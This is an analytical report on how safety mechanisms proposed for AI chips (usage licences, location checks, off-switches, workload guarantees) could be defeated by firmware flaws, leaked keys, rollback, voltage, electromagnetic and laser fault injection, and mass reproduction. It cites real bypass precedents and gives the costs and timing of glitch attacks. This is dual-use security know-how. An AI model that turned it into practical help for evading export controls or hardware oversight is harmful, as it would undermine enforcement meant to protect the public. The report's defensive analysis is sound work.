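# How Safety Features in AI Chips Could Be Bypassed: Jailbreaking, Reverse Engineering and Mass Reproduction

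## What the safety features are and who would want to remove them

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors for training and running AI models. The most common kind is the data-centre GPU, a descendant of the graphics card. Nvidia designs most of those in use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The United States restricts their export to China, but smugglers still get some of them there. Researchers, and more recently members of the US Congress, have proposed using the hardware itself to enforce part of this restriction. A chip could report its location, stop working without a valid licence, or produce proof of what it has computed. Such features are called hardware-enabled mechanisms, a term for anything in a chip or its board that verifies or enforces a rule about the chip's use. The chip's owner may want to remove the feature and has physical access to the chip, often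 for years and behind locked doors.

Chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are physical objects and that a few companies dominate their supply chain. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them need not affect the chips in cars or washing machines. Frontier developers also need many of these chips, in quantities that inspectors can count. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives two examples: Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, under export controls, used 2,048 of the weaker H800 for its V3 model.

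The proposal goes back to two think-tank papers published in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, argued that if chips could enforce limits on their own use, the government could aim its export controls at particular users and leave more of the market open. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, looked for technical features that might exempt a chip from controls that would otherwise cover it. CNAS acknowledged that although commercial chips already contain much of the necessary machinery, their makers did not typically design it to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

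### Four proposed features

Location verification gives a regulator evidence of where a chip is. In the most promising version, servers at known locations send the chip a message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's CSET, rates this method, backed by physical inspections, as the most robust and feasible one, though with significant shortcomings. The Chip Security Act, in the text that went to the House Rules Committee in June 2026, would require exported chips to carry some mechanism for detecting diversion.

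Usage licensing works much like a software subscription. The chip runs only while it holds a current licence, a small signed file from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS proposes putting the licence check in a hardened "security module" on every data-centre AI chip. The module would also require up-to-date firmware, the low-level code that manages the chip. A regulator could decline to renew the licence if the owner had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or refused a lawful inspection of its use.

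An off-switch lets somebody other than the owner disable a chip by command. If the owner cuts the network cable, the command never arrives and the chip keeps running, whereas a licensed chip would eventually stop when its licence ran out. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that such a feature would give hackers a way in. Petrie and Aarne, who want hardware controls, lend that worry some support by warning that a state could plant a hidden trigger to sabotage another state's accelerators.

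Verified claims about workloads are the most ambitious of the four. An AI developer might want to prove that training a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic unit of computing work), without showing anyone the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for this called flexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. Its two main parts are a *guarantee processor* and a *secure enclosure*. Data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which checks them against a rule and signs a certificate if the workload complies. The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys so that the device can no longer sign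 anything. The circuit can optionally destroy the AI chip as well.

The guarantee processor does not have to rely on the accelerator's reports of its own work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the calculations of one of the 192 computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. This would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's power and catch some false reports. The processor could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the AI chip unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months.

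### The parts they share

All four features depend on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. The other mechanisms are meant to keep private keys secret and ensure that the correct code checks the signatures.

The *root of trust* is the small part of a chip on which the rest of its security relies, usually some fixed code and a key. In *secure boot*, this code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the next. Secure boot alone would still accept older firmware with known bugs, because the manufacturer signed that too. With *rollback protection*, the chip keeps a minimum version number in secure memory and will not load anything older, even if its signature is valid.

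Each chip also needs its own secret key to distinguish it from other chips. Manufacturers can write the key into *fuses*, tiny links that a current can break, or *antifuses*, which start out disconnected until a high voltage permanently joins them. Both store the key permanently in the chip's structure, where an attacker could try to find it with a good enough microscope. A *physically unclonable function*, or PUF, avoids storing the key. Instead, it derives the key each time from random variation left over from manufacturing, such as the pattern into which a block of memory cells settles at power-up. This protects the key only partly, because the key still passes through wires and registers whenever the chip uses it, and Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker could try to read it there.

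A chip with a device key can perform *attestation*, which means producing a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. A remote verifier checks this statement against the manufacturer's list of public keys. The software often runs inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE, or secure enclave), a protected area of a processor that should keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. A TEE can provide good evidence about a job that ran inside it, but it can't stop the owner from running a different job outside it, so Petrie and Aarne classify TEE-based software as a tool for verification, not enforcement.

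### What exists at the end of 2026

The shared parts are already used in commercial products. CNAS lists the iPhone, whose on-chip checks block unauthorised applications, and Google's data centres, where the company remotely checks that nobody has compromised its chips. Nvidia offers a trusted execution environment (TEE) for its GPUs under the name Confidential Computing. When Petrie and Aarne described it in April 2025, it was an early-access release that covered only a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

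Of the four features, location verification is the furthest along. Nvidia introduced a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November that the company will require "neoclouds" (newer firms that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it to verify where their chips are. The service already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. It uses server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It therefore reports on chips but does not lock them. Nvidia may be able to go further. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that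 the tracking in the Chip Security Act is feasible, although the company has put nothing in writing.

Only parts of workload verification have been prototyped. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use, but the complete device, with guarantee processor and enclosure, remains a proposal. Regulatory licensing of AI chips is also still a proposal, although CNAS notes that some companies already sell other hardware with operating licences. The off-switch is a proposal too, and the largest AI chip designer publicly rejects it.

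These features could take years to arrive. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to build flexHEG into all the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older, unprotected chips stop being useful at the frontier. If manufacturers had started the day that paper came out, the changeover would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Retrofitting a component onto existing boards, or changing only the firmware, would be faster, but an add-on is easier to detach, and new firmware relies on whatever hardware security the chip already has.

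### One licence, from request to approval

Following a single licence is the easiest way to see the weak points. The path below combines CNAS's security module with the standard parts above. A real design would differ in the details.

1. The security module writes a request. It contains the chip's identity, its firmware version and a fresh random number, and the module signs it with the device key. *An attacker who extracts that key can sign requests in the chip's name from any other machine.*
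2. The request travels to the licensing office through the owner's own server and network. *The owner can block, delay or record anything on this stretch.* That achieves little by itself: a changed message fails the signature check, an old one carries the wrong random number, and silence only brings the expiry date closer.
3. The office checks the signature, looks up who should have the chip and decides. *Here the targets are people and records: false paperwork, a bribed clerk, an altered registry.* The office also holds the private key that signs licences. *A thief who copies it can license every chip in the world that accepts it.*
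4. The signed licence comes back, and the chip's firmware checks it. *A bug in the checking code may let a false licence through.* So may *fault injection*, also called glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the chip with a voltage dip, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser so that it makes a useful mistake.
5. The module stores the licence and counts down, either by the clock or by the amount of work done. *Stopping the clock or resetting the counter turns a short licence into a permanent one.*
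6. The module allows the computing cores to run. *If that permission travels along an exposed wire, the attacker can ignore everything above and supply the signal directly.* Putting the module on the same piece of silicon as the cores makes this much harder.

Someone at the factory may have bypassed the safety features before step 1, by planting a flaw in the design or diverting parts before the protective component is added. The device key in step 1 may also leak without anyone opening the chip, through a *side channel*, which is information that escapes in a device's power use, timing, emissions or memory traffic.

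Petrie and Aarne list two more attacks that leave every lock working. An owner can disguise a forbidden workload so that the rule's logic misclassifies it, or secretly connect two groups of chips that are recorded as separate and train on both together.

### How one break becomes many

This report covers three routes to bypassing the safety features. *Jailbreaking* means making a device run code or perform work that its protections should block. *Reverse engineering* means recovering a device's design, firmware or secrets by studying the finished product. *Mass reproduction* means repeating a successful bypass on many devices, or manufacturing many devices without the protection.

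In practice, these methods tend to overlap. A laboratory might destroy a few chips to extract a readable copy of the firmware, and someone studying that copy might find a bug in the licence check. Every chip with that firmware has the same bug, so the laboratory's expensive work yields a cheap jailbreak that people without a laboratory can use. After that, the important figure is the *marginal cost per chip*, the cost of unlocking one more chip once the method is known.

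Petrie and Aarne give an example of a defence that is strong on each device but can be defeated on all of them at once. Suppose that a chip cannot work without its firmware, and that only a key from the PUF in its enclosure can decrypt that firmware. Opening the enclosure destroys the key and disables the chip. But the firmware is the same for all chips of the model, so an attacker who gets one readable copy, perhaps from a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer, can make all of them work again. Secrets that differ from chip to chip avoid this problem but have others.

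### Who attacks, and how many chips they need

How strong the protection must be depends on who is trying to remove it. The most important distinction is between a *covert adversary*, who cheats only if it expects not to get caught, and an *overt adversary*, who cheats openly. A *tamper-evident* device may be enough against a covert adversary, because opening it leaves traces that an inspector could find. Traces do not deter an overt adversary, so stopping one takes a *tamper-responsive* device, which erases its keys or disables itself when someone tries to open it.

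Petrie and Aarne apply this to four situations in an appendix on threat models. Under domestic oversight, the adversary is a company that wants to evade its own government's rules. It acts covertly and with few people, since any employee might report it. It can tamper with a limited number of chips and tell inspectors they were lost. If it rents its computing from a cloud provider, it has no physical access to the chips. Their precedent is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in rigging cars to pass emissions tests, so the need to involve few people may not be much reassurance.

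When a treaty calls for verification, the adversary is a state. It still acts covertly, because a state that broke the treaty openly would leave nothing to verify, but it could assign hundreds of specialists to the task. It may also have helped design the device, as a condition of trusting it, which would have given it the chance to leave in a subtle weakness that only its own people know about.

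Treaty enforcement places the greatest demands on the hardware, because the chips have to keep enforcing the rule even after the state that owns them has renounced it. That state no longer fears inspectors, and it can assign thousands of experts to disable the protection and set up something like a production line for doing so.

The fourth case is theft. Here the owner wants the protection to work, and the adversary is an outsider or a rogue employee trying to steal the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

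This scheme has no separate category for smugglers, though most current policy is aimed at them. They seem to fit two of its categories in turn. A smuggler is covert while the chips are crossing borders. Once the chips are in a country that admits no inspectors, the new owner faces no consequences for breaking a seal, so tamper evidence alone offers little protection.

The number of chips an attacker must break matters as much as the attacker's skill. Every chip that runs a model must have access to its weights, so someone stealing the weights may need to break only one chip, once, almost however difficult or expensive that is. Someone evading a licence wants computing power, which requires thousands of working chips, possibly millions. If breaking each chip took two days of laboratory work (an invented figure), the thief would need two days, but a single workbench would need almost 88 years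 to free the 16,000 chips that Meta used for Llama 3. If the process destroyed one chip in five, the attacker would have to start with 20,000. A firmware bug that worked on every chip would remove the defender's advantage, because the attacker would no longer need to do laboratory work on each one.

Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for circumvention to cost more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances, rather than for perfect security. They think a nation-state could probably defeat the best secure enclosures available today, and they say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

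## Jailbreaking through firmware

The cheapest way to remove a restriction from a chip is to change the code it runs, without opening the chip itself. Secure boot is the main obstacle. An owner could delete the licence check from a copy of the firmware, but the edited copy would no longer match the manufacturer's signature, so the chip would not run it.

A valid signature shows only that the manufacturer approved the code. The code may still contain mistakes, and the manufacturer may have approved it years ago or by accident.

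### How a chain of signed code fails

The most ordinary failure is a bug in firmware that the manufacturer wrote and signed in the normal way. Firmware has to read files and messages from the owner, including licences, and it has to read some of them before it can tell whether a signature is valid. If it mishandles a malformed file, the owner may be able to make the chip run instructions hidden in that file. An attacker can look for such bugs in several places because, as Petrie and Aarne note, an accelerator's components typically have their own firmware, and several companies make those components.

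A manufacturer can usually fix such a bug with an update, but not if the bug is in the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which is built permanently into the silicon. In 2018 hackers published a flaw in the boot ROM of the Nintendo Switch, a games console with an Nvidia processor. The code did not check a length supplied by an attached computer, which allowed that computer to take control before any signature check. Nintendo could fix the flaw only in consoles it had not yet made. Apple had the same problem with checkm8, a flaw published in 2019 that affected several generations of iPhones. Anyone using checkm8 had to connect the phone by cable and repeat the process after every restart. These steps are inconvenient with a phone, but they would be a minor obstacle for a data-centre operator, whose machines are already cabled and who can automate what happens at start-up.

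The signature check itself can be weak. AMD's processors accept updates to their microcode, the lowest-level instructions in the chip, only if AMD has signed them. A signature normally covers a short fingerprint of a file instead of the whole file, so it must be practically impossible to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Google researchers found that AMD had computed fingerprints with a function that is safe only while its key stays secret, and had used an example key printed in a public standard. This flaw, disclosed in 2025 as CVE-2024-56161, let them make processors accept their own microcode. The attack requires administrator rights on the machine, which the owner of an AI chip already has.

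Even a well-built signature check relies on cryptography that may weaken over time. In September 2026, researchers forged signatures in RSA, a widely used older scheme, without finding the private key. According to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026), the technique is practical against 1,024-bit keys, which are already obsolete, and lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. Fault injection can also make a sound check give the wrong result, but the attacker has to work on the hardware.

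Someone who has the manufacturer's private signing key can sign modified firmware that the chip will accept, without exploiting a flaw. A thief might copy the key, an employee might misuse it, or outsiders might calculate it, as they did with Sony's PlayStation 3 after Sony made a mistake in producing its signatures. Recovery is difficult because chips already sold will still accept firmware signed with that key. The manufacturer can revoke the key only if it designed the chip to allow this, and only on chips that receive the instruction.

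A chip's owner can return to an older firmware version without a new flaw or a stolen key. Rollback protection only partly prevents this, because the owner can still install any version above the chip's minimum. If the minimum is version 10 and the manufacturer has since released versions 11 to 20, the owner can install whichever of those ten has the most useful bug.

Finally, the manufacturer can release an official build that leaves out the restriction, as Nvidia did in 2021. That case is also the closest GPU precedent for a chip that limits what its owner can do with it.

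### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

People used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum by doing enormous numbers of trial calculations, called hashes, in the hope of a reward. Graphics cards are good at this, and by early 2021 miners were competing with gamers for them. Nvidia wanted its GeForce cards to go to gamers, so in February 2021 it introduced a limiter, starting with the GeForce RTX 3060, that was meant to detect Ethereum mining and slow it to about half speed. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* describes the limiter as a combination of changes to the hardware, the BIOS (the card's start-up firmware) and the driver (the software on the owner's computer that operates the card).

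Stories of a hack began to circulate within weeks. Some were wrong. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, explained on 16 March that the miners in those stories had been collecting a different currency, not Ethereum. The hack reported on 15 March was real. The first account involved a special BIOS as well as a new test version of Nvidia's driver, numbered 470.05, but the driver alone was enough. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* reports a test on one card in which only the driver changed. The card managed just under 22 million hashes a second with the earlier driver and just under 42 million with 470.05.

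Nvidia told reporters that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations, according to TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* The company withdrew the driver, but HotHardware noted that many other sites already had copies.

Nvidia then revised the limiter and extended it to nearly all the cards in the same series. NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, recovered 70% of full mining speed in August 2021. In May 2022 it reached 100% on every limited card except two, and the Polish site Benchmark.pl confirmed the result, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates the announcement to 7 May. The two exceptions had a third version of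 the limiter, and on 19 May NiceHash announced that it could get 90% of full speed from those as well, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). The first version was bypassed after about a month, while the second was partly bypassed after a few months and fully bypassed after about a year. Even a partial bypass was useful to miners, since going from 50% to 70% of full speed gives 40% more output from the same card.

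A licence check on a data-centre chip would have some advantages over the limiter. It would only turn the chip on or off, so it would not have to tell forbidden work from permitted work. It could run entirely in firmware behind secure boot, whereas part of the limiter was in a driver on the owner's computer. Rollback protection might also let the manufacturer retire a mistaken release on chips whose owners accept the next update. By contrast, when Nvidia withdrew driver 470.05, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

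The attackers would also be different, which may make the problem worse. NiceHash publicly announced each improvement, so Nvidia could learn from the news that its restrictions had been bypassed. A smuggler or a state that had unlocked thousands of AI chips would have good reason to keep it secret, and the manufacturer might keep shipping chips with the same flaw for years.

Test firmware would remain a risk for any chip. Engineers need builds with the restrictions turned off, so those builds will exist somewhere in the company. A sensible precaution is to sign them with a separate key that only test chips accept, so that a leaked copy would not run on a customer's chip.

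### Licences delivered by a firmware update

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, looked for the simplest licensing scheme that a manufacturer could add to existing chips. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip needs no network connection. The owner of an isolated cluster could email a list of device numbers to the regulator and load the licences the regulator sent back. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six months, and deployment about a year, compared with two to four years for dedicated hardware.

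Each licence contains the number of the chip it is for, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre GPU, that is a little under a week of running time. The scheme works as follows:

1. Secure boot checks the firmware and starts it.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. The device number must match the chip, the licence number must be higher than any used before, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance), and the regulator's signature must be valid.
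3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computing.
4. If one passes, the firmware records its number so that nobody can use it again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The design needs firmware verification, rollback protection and some permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documentation that the H100 has all of these. The documentation does not cover how much of the secure memory is free, which could limit how many licences a chip can use. Petrie suggests recording used licences in the chip's fuses, of which perhaps tens or hundreds are spare. If each licence uses one fuse and the chip should last five years, licences would have to last 18 days on average with 100 spare fuses, or three months with 20. Restarts would use up the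 fuses faster, because the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off and then needs a new licence.

Alternatively, the chip can generate a fresh request, containing a random number, each time it starts or runs out of allowance, so that it doesn't need to store a record of which licences it has used. This permits licences of any length, but it makes the system more complicated and requires the regulator to answer promptly.

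Some of the attacks Petrie considers don't target the chain of signatures. The owner might interfere with the meter, find a way of using the chip that avoids the check, or disable the part that halts the chip. Petrie proposes comparing several meters, discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree, and tying the check to operations the chip must perform often. Failures of signed code are more serious because they could spread cheaply. The table shows how each of these failures would affect offline licensing.

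| Failure | Effect on offline licensing | Remedy for chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in signed firmware | The owner may skip the check on any chip that can load that release | An update that also raises the minimum version |
| Flaw in the boot ROM | The owner may load firmware with no licence check | None |
| Weak signature check | The owner can forge firmware or licences, depending on which check is weak | An update, unless the weak check is in permanent code |
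| Leaked manufacturer's key | Anyone with the key can sign unrestricted firmware | Revoking the key, if the chip allows it |
| Leaked regulator's key | Anyone with the key can write licences | An update containing a new public key |
| Return to an older version | The chip runs firmware from before licensing began | Raising the minimum version |
| Official build without the restriction | Any customer who gets a copy can use it | Raising the minimum version above that build |

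Petrie suggests protecting the regulator's key by requiring several regulators, or a fraction of an approved group such as two thirds, to sign each licence. A thief would then need several keys. This would not help if the manufacturer's key leaked, because whoever had it could sign firmware that ignores licences. Petrie and Aarne apply the same idea to the code itself. Their flexHEG device would accept an update to its rules only if enough of the parties named in advance approved it.

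### Updates that the owner does not want

The best time to remove a flaw is before the chip leaves the factory. For a small piece of code, engineers can use *formal verification*. They write down exactly what the program should do and produce a computer-checked mathematical proof that it does so for every possible input. The licence check in step 2 is short enough to be a good candidate, and the boot ROM is the most important code to verify because nobody can correct it later. However, the proof covers only what the engineers specified. If they verify the licence check but not the code that reads files from the network, an attacker may exploit a flaw in the network code to switch off the licence check. A proof also doesn't prevent someone from stealing the signing key.

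For the rest of the firmware, Petrie recommends thorough testing before each release, review by outsiders and a bug bounty, which pays researchers who find flaws and report them privately. Outside review matters because a chip maker may care more about keeping costs down and not disturbing customers than about security. Petrie proposes either requiring manufacturers to pay the bounties or relaxing export controls on their chips if nobody finds significant bugs. The second incentive seems risky, since it would also reward a company for making its firmware hard to examine.

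When someone finds a flaw after release, the manufacturer can issue corrected firmware and raise the minimum allowed version. The regulator can then refuse new licences to any chip that does not prove by attestation that it has installed the update. Short licences make this refusal effective. If licences last a week, a law-abiding owner who ignores the update can keep computing for at most a week, plus the time covered by any licences in reserve. Petrie points out that owners might stockpile licences for this situation, and suggests that regulators ask for attested evidence that owners have used their existing licences before issuing more.

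This pressure to install the patch only affects owners who need another licence. An owner who has already exploited the flaw can keep using the chip without one, and so has no reason to install the patch. Fast patching therefore limits how many chips an attacker can unlock, but it does not relock chips that are already unlocked.

Rollback protection, which stops a chip from installing firmware older than a set minimum version, also fails to protect chips in storage. Suppose version 12 of the firmware contains a serious bug, and the manufacturer fixes it in version 13 within days. A smuggler has a crate of chips that left the factory with version 11 installed and set as the minimum. Version 12 is newer than the minimum and has a valid signature, so the smuggler can install it a year later and use the bug. These chips would get the fix only if someone installed it. A single bad release can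 therefore remain useful to attackers for as long as chips made before the fix are in circulation. A manufacturer could reduce the problem by giving new chips licences that expire on a date as well as after a number of cycles, but that would help only if the bug did not let the owner bypass the licence check.

Chips sold before licensing begins are even harder to reach. Petrie suggests legally requiring their owners to update, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. A large cloud company would probably comply, but someone running smuggled GPUs in a country outside the regulator's jurisdiction has little to lose by refusing. Export controls are mainly aimed at owners like this.

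Petrie presents firmware licensing as a partial solution that could be ready sooner than better hardware, and that limited claim seems sound. Licensing would hinder ordinary thieves and companies that cannot risk openly breaking the rules. However, it would stop a buyer who can hide thousands of chips only until someone found the first exploitable bug.

### AI models and the search for flaws

How long that takes may depend increasingly on AI. Much of the strongest recent evidence comes from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found using a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. AES is the most widely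 used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected systems in use.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security now depends on, while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. They plan to move their own systems to *post-quantum* cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

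There is also some doubt about the new algorithms. Days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research that weakens the mathematical case for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards. ML-DSA is a signature scheme, which makes it a natural candidate for signing firmware. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports Anthropic as saying that its method breaks neither standard in practice, but that the company is "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. The weaknesses in the joint announcement are unrelated to this research and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

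The danger for AI chips is that an attacker could forge the manufacturer's signature, which would have the same effect as a leaked signing key but leave no theft to discover. The signature scheme for the first stage of secure boot is typically fixed when the chip is made, so an update may not be able to replace it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) raised the same general concern on 2 December in an advisory that told operators of national security systems to identify equipment they cannot patch, Otto reports. The agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, but commercial data centres have no such requirement.

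Chip licences and firmware signatures need to stay secure only while the chip is still worth running, because a forgery is useless after that. Private messages often need longer protection, since a spy can record an encrypted message now and read it if the cipher fails decades later. A designer could also require two signatures on each firmware release, based on unrelated mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. This would take a little more memory and start-up time, which matters little on a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

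None of these announcements describes a flaw in an AI chip's firmware, and breaking a cipher is a different task from finding a programming mistake. Still, both manufacturers and attackers could use similar models to look for flaws in firmware. The manufacturer has the advantage before release, because it has the source code and can have a model search it for as long as it likes. Once the chips are sold, an attacker can study the same firmware for years with better and better models, while the manufacturer's fixes protect only chips whose owners install them. Anthropic and OpenAI say that they are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography, but those safeguards would not restrain a government with capable models of its own.

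## Forcing errors with voltage, pulses and light

Fault injection, or glitching, can work without the mistakes a firmware jailbreak depends on, such as a bug, a leaked key or a careless release. The attacker disturbs the chip while it runs correct code, causing it to compute something wrong.

### Why a brief disturbance changes what a processor does

A processor keeps time with a clock. At each tick, a row of tiny memory cells sends its bits into a block of logic, and at the next tick another row of cells stores the result. The result has to arrive in time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of fault attacks, give the condition that a designer must meet. Slightly simplified, it is:

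*T*<sub>clock</sub> > *t*<sub>send</sub> + *t*<sub>logic</sub> + *t*<sub>settle</sub>

Here *T*<sub>clock</sub> is the time between ticks, *t*<sub>send</sub> is how long the first cells take to send their bits, *t*<sub>logic</sub> is the delay along the slowest path through the logic, and *t*<sub>settle</sub> is how long the result must hold steady before the second cells can store it.

Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. Suppose the ticks come every 1 nanosecond and the three delays add up to 0.9 nanoseconds (invented figures). If a dip in the supply voltage slows everything by 15%, the total rises to 1.035 nanoseconds and some bits arrive after the tick. The second row of cells then stores an old or half-finished value. When the dip ends, the chip runs normally again, but with one wrong value inside it.

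If that value was part of an instruction, the processor may carry out a different instruction. Often the replacement does nothing important, so the effect is the same as skipping the original.

Skipping an instruction is especially useful against secure boot. Checking a signature takes a lot of arithmetic, but it ends with an instruction that stops the chip if the signature is invalid. If the processor skips that instruction, it runs the unsigned firmware. A longer key or a better signature scheme would not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to forge a signature or find a key.

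### Voltage, electromagnetic pulses and lasers

The cheapest way to force an error is to interrupt the power supply briefly. Tampering with the clock signal so that the next tick comes too early has much the same effect. Both methods disturb everything that shares the supply or the clock, so the attacker can time the fault but has little control over where it occurs.

An electromagnetic pulse is more selective. The attacker sends a burst of current through a small coil held close to the chip, which briefly changes the voltage in nearby circuits. A laser is even more selective and can flip a single stored bit, because its light knocks electrons loose in the silicon and creates a current. The packaging and the metal wiring on the front of the chip block the light, so the attacker normally has to expose the back of the silicon and shine infrared light through it.

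The costs and success rates below are estimates that Liu and colleagues collected from tool prices and published experiments.

| Method | Equipment cost | What it disturbs | Open the package? | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock | $50 to $600 | Everything on that supply or clock | No | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | $4,000 to over $10,000 | The area near the coil | No | About 2% |
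| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | As little as one bit | Yes | Almost 100% |

These figures are rough. The survey's appendix also lists a $10 electromagnetic attack that made some simple processors skip an instruction. The success rates come from different experiments on different chips, so the gap between 1.4% and 2% means very little.

### The arithmetic of trying again

A glitch rarely works the first time, because the attacker has to find the right moment and strength, and even then the outcome is partly luck. Attackers usually have a machine restart the chip and try again, for hours or weeks. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and the mean number of attempts needed is 1/*p*.

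Suppose *p* is one in a million and each restart takes two seconds. The mean wait is then two million seconds, or about 23 days. An attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within that time and a 95% chance within 69 days. Running ten boards in parallel would reduce the mean wait for the first success to 2.3 days.

Liu and colleagues recommend judging an attack by its average time to success, because a low success rate matters little if attempts are fast. On average, an attack that works 1% of the time takes ten minutes at ten attempts a minute, while one that works 0.1% of the time takes one minute at 1,000 attempts a minute.

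Designers can make this much harder by writing the code so that an attacker needs two faults in the same start-up. If each fault has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the two are independent, both succeed once in 10,000 attempts on average. At two seconds per restart, the average wait rises from a little over three minutes to five and a half hours. If each fault had a one-in-a-million chance, the average wait would rise from 23 days to about 63,000 years.

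Those figures assume that the attacker already knows when to trigger each glitch. Suppose there are 1,000 possible moments for each one. If nothing visible happens until both succeed, the attacker has a million combinations to search, and each may need many attempts. But if the attacker can see when the first glitch has worked, they can tune the two in turn, with only 2,000 settings to search. This is a good reason for a chip to reveal as little as possible about its progress through start-up.

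Double faults are nevertheless practical. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux used two laser faults to attack a chip that Analog Devices sells specifically for storing secrets and authenticating other equipment.

### A prize for breaking a microcontroller

Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, ran an unusually open contest to test fault countermeasures. In August 2024 it released the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) that costs about a dollar. The chip has secure boot and four glitch detectors, which reset it when they sense a disturbance. It also has a *redundancy coprocessor*, which halts the chip if the start-up code skips a step or runs out of order. Two independent firms had tested the secure boot and the detectors for months before the contest, according to the security company IOActive.

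Raspberry Pi then offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from the chip's antifuse memory within a month. Nobody succeeded, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Four valid entries arrived, and Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company paid all four in full. Hextree, a firm it had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) presented all five attacks in *Security through Transparency* at WOOT, a research conference on attack techniques.

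| Attack | What it defeated | In the revised chip |
|---|---|---|
| Power fault while the chip reads its settings (Cullen) | The settings that disable some processor cores and the debugging port | Fixed |
| Voltage glitch during a restart command (Muench) | Secure boot, because the chip ran unsigned code | Fixed |
| Laser pulse just before the signature check (Courdesses) | Secure boot, because the chip checked one piece of data and ran another | Fixed |
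| Two electromagnetic pulses (Hextree) | The locks on protected memory | Fixed |
| Imaging with an ion beam (IOActive) | The secrecy of the antifuse memory itself | Not fixed |

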